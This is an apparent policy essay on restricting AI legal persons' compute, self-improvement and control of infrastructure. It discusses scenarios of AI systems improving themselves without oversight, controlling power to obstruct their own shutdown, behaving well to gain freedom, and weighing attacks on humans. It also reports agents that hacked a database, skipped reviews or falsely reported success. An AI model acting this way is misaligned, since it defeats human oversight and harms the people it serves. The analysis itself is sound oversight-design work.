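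The provider must also remain under human control. If an AI legal person could buy a controlling stake in a cloud company, or the company let an AI system decide which accounts to suspend, the system renting the compute might also be the one deciding whether to cut it off. The ownership and control tests for companies that hold large amounts of compute would therefore have to apply to cloud providers first.

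## Whether a purchase ban would stop an AI from improving itself

The main reason to bar AI legal persons from acquiring compute is that they might use it to become more capable. Self-improvement is any work an AI system does or pays for that produces a better version of itself, or a successor that carries on its goals. This includes retraining the system's weights, training a new model, and writing software that gets better results from the same weights.

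Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate the inputs to this work:

- training compute, for the run that produces the final weights
- experimental compute, for testing ideas beforehand
- inference compute, which runs the AI systems that do research
- human research labour
- data
- algorithmic efficiency, which lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute

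A purchase ban restricts only the three kinds of compute, and only if the AI system has to own the chips. Final training runs use little of a developer's compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research and development compute for them in 2024, and the rest for experiments.

### What $10 million of rented compute can train

At $2.50 an hour, $10 million rents 4 million hours on H100 accelerators. An H100 can perform at most 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. The total would be 4,000,000 × 3,600 × 989.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4, or about 5.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

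| Model | Training operations | What $10 million would provide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 18 times as much |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 27 percent |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 15 percent |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1 percent |

OpenAI and Meta published the figures for GPT-3 and Llama. The other two are outside estimates, and such estimates have become less certain since 2024 because developers disclose little.

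Matching Grok 4's training run would cost about $880 million at these prices, not counting experiments. If the renter divided its $10 million as OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, only $1 million would go to the final training run, enough for about twice the compute used to train GPT-3. The renter could save on experiments by copying a published method, but it would then probably get a model no better than the published one.

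At this budget, an AI legal person could not afford to rent enough compute for a frontier training run, so the purchase ban adds little further restriction. With a billion dollars, it could rent enough for a training run on the scale of Grok 4's, if a provider had enough free chips and the law did not cap rentals.

### How efficiency gains erode a cap

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

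Other estimates vary widely. The same paper collects several, including a factor of 3 a year for pretraining, the long first stage of training, and 3.5 or 10 for the whole process. One analysis found that pretraining gains depend on scale, with a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for frontier ones. The table includes 6 as a value between the higher estimates. It shows how long it would be before $10 million was enough to match a run that needs 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, if chips and prices stayed the same. The last column shows how far a regulator would have to lower a holding cap of 100,000 TPP, or six H200s, to keep its effect constant.

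| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until $10 million is enough | Equivalent cap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11.0 | 44,000 TPP (two H200s) |
| 3 times | 4.1 | 11,000 TPP (four H20s) |
| 6 times | 2.5 | 2,800 TPP (one H20) |
| 10 times | 1.9 | 1,000 TPP (less than one H20) |

If the yearly gain were threefold, the regulator would have to take away all six H200s within two years, which *Ralls* would make difficult. If it were tenfold, the cap would soon be too low for ordinary bookkeeping.

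These gains help an AI legal person only if it discovers or learns of the better methods, and leading developers keep many of them secret. A system limited to small training runs might also gain at a rate closer to the lowest. Training compute for leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, so a capped system could become more capable every year and still fall further behind them. That would be reassuring if the system had to defeat well-equipped human defenders, but less so if it only had to become good enough to design a pathogen.

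### What the ban changes on each route

A purchase ban would change almost nothing for a single training run, because renting is far less expensive than buying. Renting 5,600 accelerators for 30 days costs $10 million, while buying them would cost $280 million. Over five years of steady use, however, renting provides about a third fewer hours than buying for the same money. Renting also lets the provider see more of the work.

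**Paying a developer.** An AI legal person could hire an AI company to train its successor. The company would own or rent the accelerators and hand over the finished weights, so the AI would acquire a service and a file. This would cost more than buying the compute directly, because part of the fee would cover staff and profit. If that part were a quarter of a $10 million fee, the remaining $7.5 million would pay for about 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The training would also be more visible, because the company's staff would choose the data, test the model and know whom it was for.

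That visibility may decline. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work done autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. They warn that much of this automation could go unnoticed by outsiders. If a client commissions a successor from a heavily automated developer, few humans may know much about the successor.

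**Investing or lending.** A minority stake in a data-centre company gives an AI legal person a share of the profits but no right to run programs there. If it instead lends the company $10 million at 8 percent interest, it earns $800,000 a year and still gets its $10 million back. At $2.50 per accelerator-hour, a year's interest is enough to rent 320,000 hours, which would keep about 37 accelerators running all year. A purchase ban delays the investor, who has to wait for income before renting. If the borrower repaid the loan in computing time, the arrangement would be a prepaid rental, and a rental cap should count it as one.

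**Hiring researchers.** The ban doesn't cover human labour, so it leaves the price of that labour unchanged. The value of human labour to an AI system depends on what humans can find that the system can't. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied attempts to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up (Cunningham and colleagues). AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. An AI legal person might therefore get its best returns by doing the easy work itself and paying humans, who would know what they were working on, to do the rest.

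A purchase ban would not stop an AI system from improving the algorithms it runs on compute it already has. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better AI technology: each unit of compute yields more research, and AI systems can take over tasks that previously needed humans. An AI that owned six chips and could not buy more would still benefit from both effects.

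*TasteVal* (2026) tested whether an AI doing research gets more out of its experiments by thinking harder. It ran Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort and in a fourth setup that made it keep thinking between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. The system's compute multiplier, a measure of how much more it got from a given amount of compute, rose as it thought more. But thinking also uses compute, so a system with capped compute would have to divert some from its experiments or its paid work.

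### Does scarce compute limit AI research?

A strict limit on compute will slow self-improvement even for a very clever system if AI research needs ever more experiments, but it will matter much less if careful thinking can replace most of them.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This elasticity measures how much firms change their ratio of compute to labour when the relative price changes. If it is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes and enough extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of compute, but if it is below 1, they are complements and extra researchers eventually add almost nothing.

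Their two models gave opposite results. The baseline model, which counts raw compute, produced an elasticity of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms spent a growing share of their money on it, as expected if it can replace staff. The frontier-experiments model instead counts how many experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the firms still shifted spending towards compute. This suggests they could not do without the experiments, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that cannot replace each other at all.

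Whitfill and Wu rightly urge caution. They had only 27 observations, one for each firm and year, and had to assume that every firm's research compute was always one-third of its training compute. This assumption weakens the frontier-experiments model most, because it fixes in advance the number of large experiments a firm can run, which the model is used to study. The baseline result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. Another method lowered it to 0.89, slightly on the complements side, although the margin of error includes 1.

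Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson, asks how tight a bottleneck would be even if compute and labour were complements. He uses a standard formula from economics:

speed of progress = (½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

*K* is compute, *L* is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The parameter ρ is linked to Whitfill and Wu's elasticity σ by σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so it is negative for complements. If compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, *L*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks to zero and the speed approaches a ceiling of 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>. With a ρ of −0.4, which comes from a study of American manufacturing, the ceiling is about 6 times today's pace. At −0.2 it is 32 times, and at −0.1 it is 1,024 times. With Whitfill and Wu's elasticity of 0.89, it is more than 300 times. If compute and labour are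 only weak complements, research could therefore speed up a great deal on fixed hardware.

Davidson doubts that much can be inferred about AI research from factory data. The studies mostly cover small changes in the ratio of workers to machines, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. AI researchers can also change their methods, for instance by stopping unpromising experiments early or learning from smaller ones. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, apparently without slowing algorithmic progress.

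He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He tentatively gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone will multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks. The range is based more on his judgment than on measurement. His formula also assumes that compute and labour carry equal weight today, and the ceiling changes if they do not.

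Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which progress would speed itself up without more training compute or human labour. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, and multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort, at about 1
- the response of capability to better algorithms, at about 6.5
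- the increase in research effort from one more index point

Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, so each point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI systems, and the index had risen 16 points since early 2025. That implies a gain of about 9 percent per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold, but the effect of each point will probably grow.

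The result is sensitive to the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. At 1.9, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. A system that fell short of the threshold could still improve at a steady or slowing rate, so falling short would not make it safe.

Fixed compute may also hold a system back because some algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs. A system confined to small runs could know about a better algorithm but benefit little from it. Cunningham and colleagues point out, however, that developers may have found such improvements because they were building ever larger models. A system with fixed compute would have reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs, as university researchers do now. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls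 the case for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence for it shaky.

Most of this research concerns frontier developers with large data centres. A capped AI legal person would have far less compute, which would limit its research labour as well as its experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers once AI systems reach that level. If a million chips could run the equivalent of three million researchers, six chips could run 18, and 5,600 accelerators rented for a month could run about 17,000. A strict cap would therefore constrain the AI even if thinking can replace experiments, but only if the cap also covered rentals.

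### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) questions the assumption that capable, goal-seeking systems will naturally try to improve themselves. Humans do not know how to ensure that a powerful AI shares their goals, and an AI that builds a stronger AI faces much the same problem. The successor might have different goals and be too strong to stop.

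An AI system would not clearly be safer modifying itself than building a separate successor. If its goals changed, the new version would want to keep the new ones. A system could try to stop just before its goals changed, but Salib doubts that it could predict the change unless it had a rigorous way of reading goals from its own weights. He told Lawfare that the danger of recursive self-improvement should be somewhat lower if AI systems learn to recognise this risk before they become able to improve themselves.

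*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of a book on AI risk, argues the opposite, that systems that can improve themselves probably will, because almost any goal is easier to achieve for a smarter system. They might also become able to understand and edit their own weights, which would remove much of the obstacle Salib describes.

Salib's argument is weakest for the purchases that a compute ban targets, because a system can use extra compute to run more copies of the same weights, or run them faster, and become more powerful without changing its goals. The argument also doesn't apply to a system that does not care whether its goals survive. If only a few of many AI legal persons were indifferent in this way, those few would be the ones to improve themselves.

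Salib does not rely on AI systems being reluctant to improve themselves. In the later article, he and Goldstein mention the argument in a footnote but still conclude that AI systems should have no right to self-improvement. A sudden jump in a system's power would give it reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring its other rights.

### A duty not to self-improve without oversight

The duty that Salib and Goldstein propose would apply no matter how a system gets its compute. It would cover both a rented training run and a better algorithm run on six old chips. If it also covered successors, it would apply to a contract with a developer to build one. Unlike an asset ban, it would not block harmless purchases.

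The duty could still cover harmless work if the law defined improvement broadly, such as a bookkeeping system retraining itself every night on its clients' corrected invoices. Requiring human approval for each update would be expensive, and a person who approved them all without reading them would provide no real oversight. The law could exempt small updates that improve a system only at a listed task, but someone would have to test whether the updates had also improved its other abilities.

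A breach of the asset ban is easier to detect than a breach of the duty because it involves a sale, a delivery and a machine in a building. How easily officials could detect a breach of the duty depends on the method. A large rented training run shows up in the provider's records, but an algorithm that halves a system's computing needs might leave no trace outside the system's own files.

Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a general right to privacy because it could hide the development of new capabilities. They also suggest making systems hand over copies of their weights, which would let a regulator run the same tests on copies from, say, January and June. A large gain in scores would be evidence of self-improvement, whatever method produced it. The comparison would miss improvements made only to the software around the weights, and it would fail if the copies were not the versions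 in use.

Regulators could also collect the information that Chan and colleagues want frontier developers to report, including how much of their research AI systems do and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. They suggest governments could also require independent evaluators. An AI legal person that did AI research could face the same requirements. But inspecting every AI legal person this way, including those that only do bookkeeping, would cost far more than checking a register when someone orders chips.

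Penalties also matter more for a conduct duty than for an asset ban, because a ban can stop a purchase before it happens. Suppose an unsupervised upgrade is worth $20 million to a system and auditors catch one in ten. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to deter the upgrade. If the system owns only $50 million, no fine it could pay would be enough, though the threat of losing the right to make contracts might deter it. Salib and Goldstein argue that the penalty should reflect how far a violation helped the system towards becoming ungovernable, since there may be no immediate harm to compensate. They accept that penalties set too high could make it impossible for AI systems to trade with humans.

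A legislature could limit the expensive inspections to large training runs by requiring approval above a set number of operations, whoever owns the chips. An owner running six H200s at 40 percent of peak speed performs about 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a year. A threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> would exempt that owner's ordinary training but cover the $10 million rental, which is 57 times larger. It would also apply to a developer training a successor for an AI client. If training efficiency triples every year, however, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> after two years to keep the same effect, and the owner of six H200s would then reach it in less than two months.

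## Running infrastructure under contract without owning it

An AI legal person barred from buying a power station could still win the contract to run one, and would then decide which generators to start each morning. Some existing laws deal with this kind of control by regulating who operates infrastructure or who can log in to it, regardless of who owns it.

### Dubai Ports World: a dispute over who runs the terminals

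In November 2005 Dubai Ports World, a state-owned company from the United Arab Emirates, proposed to buy P&O, a British port operator. The deal included operating terminals at several American ports but not owning the ports, as the US Treasury explained in *CFIUS and the Protection of the National Security* (2006).

Baker (2006), testifying to the Senate for the Department of Homeland Security, said that a terminal operator usually signs a long lease for waterfront land, builds a pier and a container yard, and installs cranes. It earns money by lifting containers out of ships and holding them for shippers. DP World hoped to take over the leases at 24 American terminals.

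CFIUS approved DP World's purchase on 17 January 2006. According to Beisecker's *DP World and U.S. Port Security*, the deal attracted attention only after PSA, a rival terminal operator from Singapore, dropped out. The Congressional Research Service (2007) describes the "firestorm" that followed. GovInfo's *DUBAI PORTS WORLD (company)* lists measures in Congress between 27 February and 9 March to forbid the takeover, disapprove CFIUS's review and demand the government's documents. On 9 March DP World said it would give up the American terminals. In April, *Terminal Operators and Their Role in U.S. Port and Maritime Security* (Frittelli and Lake, 2006) described the company's "failed attempt" and the proposed sale of the terminals to an American buyer.

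Baker, defending a deal his own department had helped to clear, thought the public's fears had little basis because terminal operators do not get a full view of the government's security measures. That is a fair point, but an operator could still do a lot of damage without seeing those measures, by closing the gates or leaving ships unloaded. P&O was foreign too, so the sale would have replaced a British operator with an Emirati one at the same terminals. Congress objected to the new operator even though no port had changed hands.

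DP World would have gained the leases by buying the company that held them, without bidding for them. An AI legal person could likewise acquire operating contracts by buying an engineering firm that already runs waterworks, so a law on operating contracts would have to require new approval whenever the contractor's owner changes. CFIUS could review the DP World deal because it was a takeover. An ordinary service contract usually transfers neither a business nor land, so a contractor that won one directly would probably escape CFIUS review.

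### One contractor, many clients

A managed service provider runs other organisations' computer systems under contract. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) defines the service as ongoing management of a customer's information technology by someone who connects to the customer's systems, on site or remotely. The provider might back up data, manage firewalls or watch for intruders. This work usually requires privileged access, meaning an account that can install programs, change settings and create other accounts.

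Criminals and spies attack providers to reach their clients. The UK government cites Operation Cloud Hopper, which compromised several providers and reached clients around the world, and a 2024 breach that exposed the data of about 270,000 current and former members of the British armed forces through a payroll contractor.

The July 2021 attack on Kaseya shows how access to a contractor's systems can spread to its clients. Kaseya makes VSA, a program that managed service providers use to control their clients' computers remotely. The Record's *Kaseya* reported that a group affiliated with the REvil gang exploited a flaw to take over VSA servers that Kaseya's customers ran themselves. The attackers then used those servers to send the providers' clients ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

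Kaseya counted fewer than 60 direct customers among the victims and fewer than 1,500 businesses downstream. At those upper limits, there were 25 downstream businesses for each direct customer. The security firm Huntress Labs put the figures at about 30 providers and more than 1,000 businesses, according to Dark Reading. In Sweden, the Coop supermarket chain closed hundreds of shops because a supplier for its tills used the program, although Coop itself did not.

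The attack could have affected many more businesses. Kaseya's customers managed between 800,000 and 1,000,000 small businesses, according to the company's statement in Security Affairs, so the attack reached less than 0.2 percent of them. Kaseya also said the attack never threatened critical infrastructure. Most victims were businesses like dentists' offices and small accounting firms, so the case is evidence about how many businesses such an attack can reach, not about damage to power grids.

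REvil's affiliates had to break in to get the access that an AI legal person running a managed service provider would receive from its clients on the first day of each contract. The provider would need little more than an office and some laptops, so a ban on acquiring infrastructure would not apply. A rule that covered only the provider's contracts would miss companies like Kaseya, which had no contract with the dentists. The rule would also have to cover suppliers whose software can send commands to a client's machines.

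### Texas: a ban on granting access

A Chinese businessman bought large areas of land near an Air Force base in Texas and planned a wind farm there. To keep the wind farm off the state's electricity grid, the Texas Legislature passed the *Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act* (2021), which took effect that June. The Act let him keep the land but prohibited the agreement he would have needed to connect to the grid.

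According to an official analysis for the Texas Legislature, the act bars businesses from making agreements that give certain companies "direct or remote access to or control of" critical infrastructure. The ban covers companies with owners or headquarters in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and the governor can add other countries. A parallel provision in the Texas Legislature's text on government contracts binds state agencies and local authorities.

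If a legislature added AI legal persons to the list of barred companies, the act would reach operating contracts that an asset-class ban misses. But a business violates the act only if it knows who is behind the other company, so a water utility that asks no questions has little risk of violating it. The act also exempts access that the business specifically allows for product warranty and support. Support staff often use the same privileged accounts as administrators, and Kaseya's program was a support tool.

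ALEC's *State Infrastructure Protection Act*, a model bill from a group of state legislators and companies, defines access as the ability to "approach or enter" infrastructure and control as the ability to manage or manipulate it. It bans both alike. The difference matters for AI systems, because a program that can read a reservoir's water level but cannot open a valve can still give useful advice and do much less harm than one that can. A statute would do better to separate permission to read data from permission to send commands.

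### Licences for the people at the controls

Nuclear law regulates both the reactor's owner, as UniStar found at Calvert Cliffs, and the individuals in the control room. Only someone with a personal licence from the NRC may handle the controls that directly change a reactor's power. Applicants need a medical examination, a written examination and an operating test that includes work on a simulator. The licence covers a particular plant and expires after six years. The operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep it active.

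A trainee may handle the controls if a licensed operator is present and directing the work. Staff may adjust other equipment that could affect the reactor's power only with the licensed operator's knowledge and consent. The rules already distinguish acting alone from acting under supervision, and they apply to each person who handles the controls, whoever employs them.

An AI system could take a simulator test, and probably thousands of them. But licensing human operators also relies on the person who passed being the one who turns up for work, which is harder to ensure with an AI system because its weights can change after the test. An AI operator's licence, like advance approval of an AI buyer, would have to lapse whenever the weights changed.

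When a company runs a broadcast station on someone else's licence, the FCC considers who controls the programming, staffing and finances. The licence holder may delegate daily work but must keep the final say on all three. If the other company makes the real decisions, the licence holder has transferred control without permission.

The FCC's ownership rules have also long covered agreements to programme another owner's station. A broadcaster that supplies more than 15 percent of another local station's weekly programming, or about 25 hours out of 168, counts as having a stake in it. A similar rule could treat an AI legal person that operates a power station as one of its owners, so that the station counts towards an ownership cap even if the AI holds no shares. Hours are a poor measure for a power station, though, because someone who commands it for ten minutes during a winter peak can black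 out a city. The test should instead be whether the contractor can send commands at all.

### European and British duties on contractors

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 applies security duties to medium and large managed service providers, even if they own none of the equipment they manage. Providers must control access to their systems, check their own suppliers and plan for recovery. After a significant incident, they must warn the authorities within 24 hours, then send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report, normally within a month. Their managers must approve the security measures, and member states must make it possible to hold those managers liable for breaches. A provider run by an AI system might have no manager whom the threat of liability would deter.

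Britain is close to passing similar duties. ITPro's *How the Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill could impact MSPs* reports that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate about 1,100 managed service providers, with a threshold of at least 50 employees and a turnover above €10 million. If both conditions have to apply, an AI legal person with no employees would fall below the threshold however many clients it had. Regulators could still designate it a critical supplier, and Mondaq's *United Kingdom Proposes Changes In The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes that NIS2 has no such power. A threshold for AI operators should be based on the number of clients or connected machines instead of staff.

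*A New Cyber Order* (Arzuaga, 2026) lists "large load controllers" among the companies the bill would also cover. These companies remotely raise or lower the power drawn by other people's car chargers and heating. The government's proposed threshold was 300 megawatts, about 43,000 home chargers at 7 kilowatts each. The households own the chargers, but a company that switched them all on together could strain the grid. This category is the closest in the bill to a rule on AI operators, because it depends entirely on what the company can control.

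The managed-service category leaves out some work on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The UK government's paper says that a company that supplies industrial control systems, and also maintains or updates them, would not count as a managed service provider for that work. The utility that relies on those systems already has its own duties. But an AI legal person that maintained the software for a waterworks' valves could have fewer direct duties than one that maintained its office email.

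The bill would require providers to send a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, then tell the customers who had probably been harmed. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to take the bill up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

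The Lords also added a clause that would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. In the opinion piece *Cyber security*, Miller objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. Miller's own company monitors AI agents and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection seems right. An AI legal person hired to run a pumping station without supervision would be working as agreed, and its client would have had no control to lose.

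Another set of amendments could be more useful because, according to Lord Holmes, quoted in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, they would let ministers force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing. A similar power over AI operators would let officials examine a contract before the operator received a password, much as a compute law should let them review a purchase before delivery.

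### How much AI already runs

Ordinary automation has run infrastructure for decades. Grid software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds, and safety systems shut down reactors without human input. These programs follow fixed rules that engineers can check in advance. Power and water companies seem to use AI mostly to forecast demand, detect failing equipment and suggest settings, while older software runs the machines.

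In 2016 an AI system from Google's laboratory DeepMind recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and human operators decided whether to use them. By 2018 the system was applying the settings itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of possible changes and chose the ones that would save the most energy within safety limits. The local control system checked each instruction against its own limits, and the operators could take over at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 percent.

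Tesla sells software called Autobidder that decides when grid batteries charge and sell power, and operates them accordingly. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. The South Korean utility K-water uses AI to dose chemicals at a water treatment works. These accounts come mainly from the companies involved, which have an interest in reporting success, and they do not show how common such systems are. In each case humans chose the system and could switch it off.

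In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its counterparts in several countries published guidance on AI in operational technology. They advised operators to keep humans responsible for safety, to send data out to AI systems without opening a way in where possible, and to keep a fallback that works without AI. They also warned that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology. In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged oversight and tight access controls for AI agents in general (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). Utilities are not required to follow any of this advice.

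An agent may also gain access without ownership, a contract or anyone's permission. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. Only better security, not rules on operators, could have prevented this.

### A graded rule for operation

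A rule on operating infrastructure could depend on how much the AI system can do without a human:

| Level | What the system can do | Rule for AI legal persons |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Read data and recommend settings, which a human enters | Allowed after registration |
| Supervised action | Send commands that take effect after a human approves each one | Allowed with a licence for that plant |
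| Unsupervised control | Send commands that take effect at once | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions |

An inspector can check most of this from the system's permissions. At the advice level, the utility could send data through a one-way link whose hardware cannot carry a command back. For supervised action, the inspector would test whether the control system rejects an unapproved command.

The danger depends on the agent's permissions and also, according to Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026), on the sensitivity of its task and how far the client can constrain it. Control of a dam's gates deserves stricter examination than control of the lights in its car park, even when both are supervised.

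Each command needs approval, not just the task as a whole. Miller reports that his company's agents changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews, with these actions buried 50 to 100 steps into a task. Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber told ITPro that an agent sometimes takes an action nobody intended and then reports that everything went fine. The record of commands should therefore come from the control system, which the agent cannot edit.

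Human approval can also become a formality. A cooling system that adjusts its settings every five minutes needs 288 approvals a day. At a minute each, those take 4.8 hours, so ten such sites would need six people doing nothing else for an eight-hour shift. Most would soon approve settings without reading them. Inspectors could test the staff by inserting deliberately unsafe settings. If the staff approved 40 out of 100, the regulator should treat the system as unsupervised.

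Where approving every command is impractical, a separate controller with fixed limits offers some protection. It might refuse any command that would take the pressure in a water main outside a safe range. But commands that are safe individually can still be harmful together. If 43,000 car chargers switch on in the same second, they may strain the grid even though each one stays within its normal limits. The controller would also need limits on how fast settings change and on the total load that one operator can move.

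A limit on how many people one owner may supply should also apply to operators, and should count contractors that use the same underlying model as one operator. Otherwise an AI legal person could pass every local inspection in fifty towns and still, like Kaseya, be in a position where one fault or decision affects all fifty.

Every contract should let the utility dismiss the operator at once and keep the main administrator account in human hands. These powers are of little use if nobody else can run the plant. When hackers used remote access to cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. A utility that had cut such crews to save money would have to negotiate with the AI operator it wanted to dismiss. Regular drills without the AI system would show whether the staff could still run the plant.

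### The cost of barring useful automation

Suppose a data centre uses an average of 10 megawatts for cooling and an AI system can save 30 percent of it. That is 3 megawatts, or 26,280 megawatt-hours a year. At $70 per megawatt-hour, a total ban on AI control would cost about $1.8 million a year. Letting the system act under supervision would require someone on duty around the clock, which takes about five employees. At $120,000 each, they would cost $600,000 a year, so the data centre would keep about two-thirds of the benefit if supervision did not reduce the savings.

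A small town's waterworks might save only $50,000 a year by automating, which would not pay for five people to supervise the software. In practice, the rule would limit the software to giving advice. Small utilities would lose the most, although they often have the fewest skilled staff and the most to gain from automation.

Some tasks leave no time for human approval. A battery that supports the grid has to respond within about a second when a power station fails. A controller with fixed rules can do this, so a ban on unsupervised AI would mainly mean worse decisions about when to charge and sell. The law should define AI control narrowly enough to exclude ordinary automation. Otherwise it would shut down safety systems that infrastructure already relies on.

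The cost also depends on whether the rule covers only AI legal persons or every AI system. If it covered only AI legal persons, a utility could buy the same software from a human-owned company and would lose very little. The grid would gain little protection, because an AI system without legal status can send the same harmful command. A rule for all AI systems would protect more but would affect automation already in use, including Google's cooling system. A reasonable compromise would apply the technical safeguards to every AI system and require licences only of AI legal persons. Unlike software that a utility can switch off, an AI legal person has interests of its own and can go to court to defend its contract.

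Exceptions that allow an AI system unsupervised control should depend on the worst it could do within its fixed limits. A good record under supervision is weaker evidence, since the system may be behaving well only to win more freedom. Cooling an ordinary warehouse would qualify easily. Cooling a data centre might qualify if overheated servers would just shut down and no hospital depended on them. The exception should not cover a data centre where the AI operator's own weights run, because controlling the power and cooling there would let it obstruct attempts to switch it off.

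## What a compute ban does to the incentive to cooperate

An AI legal person barred from owning missiles or running a power station can still spend its money on most things it might want. But an AI system needs compute to pursue almost any goal, and humans own nearly all of it, so compute is the obvious thing for humans to offer in trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems keep the peace because trade is worth more to them than fighting. If that is right, a compute ban weakens the incentive to cooperate by making trade worth less.

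### How trade changes the game

In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, humans and AI systems each get 3,000 points if neither side attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with a third of what they would have had if neither did.

Enforceable contracts add the option to trade. An honest trade earns each side only 3 points, but the two sides can trade again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have gained by attacking.

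Trade does not guarantee peace. It turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if it expects cooperation and to attack if it expects an attack. Peace also requires that the sides not know when trade will end, or each would have a reason to attack just before it did.

### What the bans do to the payoffs

An appendix to the article uses smaller numbers. A successful attack earns 10 and each round of honest trade adds 4, so three rounds, worth 12, outweigh an attack. If half of the AI's gain from trade is compute, a ban on both buying and renting would cut its gain to 2 a round, and trade would need six rounds to outweigh an attack. A ban on buying alone would cut the gain only to about 3.3, because over five years of steady use, renting provides about a third fewer hours of compute than buying for the same money.

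A weapons ban instead lowers the value of attacking. Weapons contribute little to most goals, so losing access to them barely reduces what the AI gains from trade. In the table, the ban halves the expected value of an attack by assumption.

| Rule | Gain per round | Value of attack | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| No buying compute | 3.3 | 10 | 4 |
| No buying or renting compute | 2 | 10 | 6 |
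| No weapons | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| No weapons, and no buying or renting compute | 2 | 5 | 3 |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured what an AI system would gain from trade or war. But they show that a weapons ban could offset some of the harm a compute ban does to cooperation.

A smaller gain from trade also means the AI needs more confidence that humans will trade. Suppose each side decides at the start either to attack or to trade for six rounds, and that if both attack, each gets 2 points. With a gain of 4 points a round, the AI does better by trading if it thinks there is at least a one in eight chance that humans will trade too. With a gain of 2, it needs at least a one in two chance.

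Discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, limits the total value of trade, however many rounds there are. Salib and Goldstein ignore it and say that including it would in general just require more rounds. If the AI values each round at three-quarters of the one before, endless trade is worth 16 today at 4 a round, about 13 at 3.3 and 8 at 2. At 2 a round, an attack worth 10 is therefore always the better choice.

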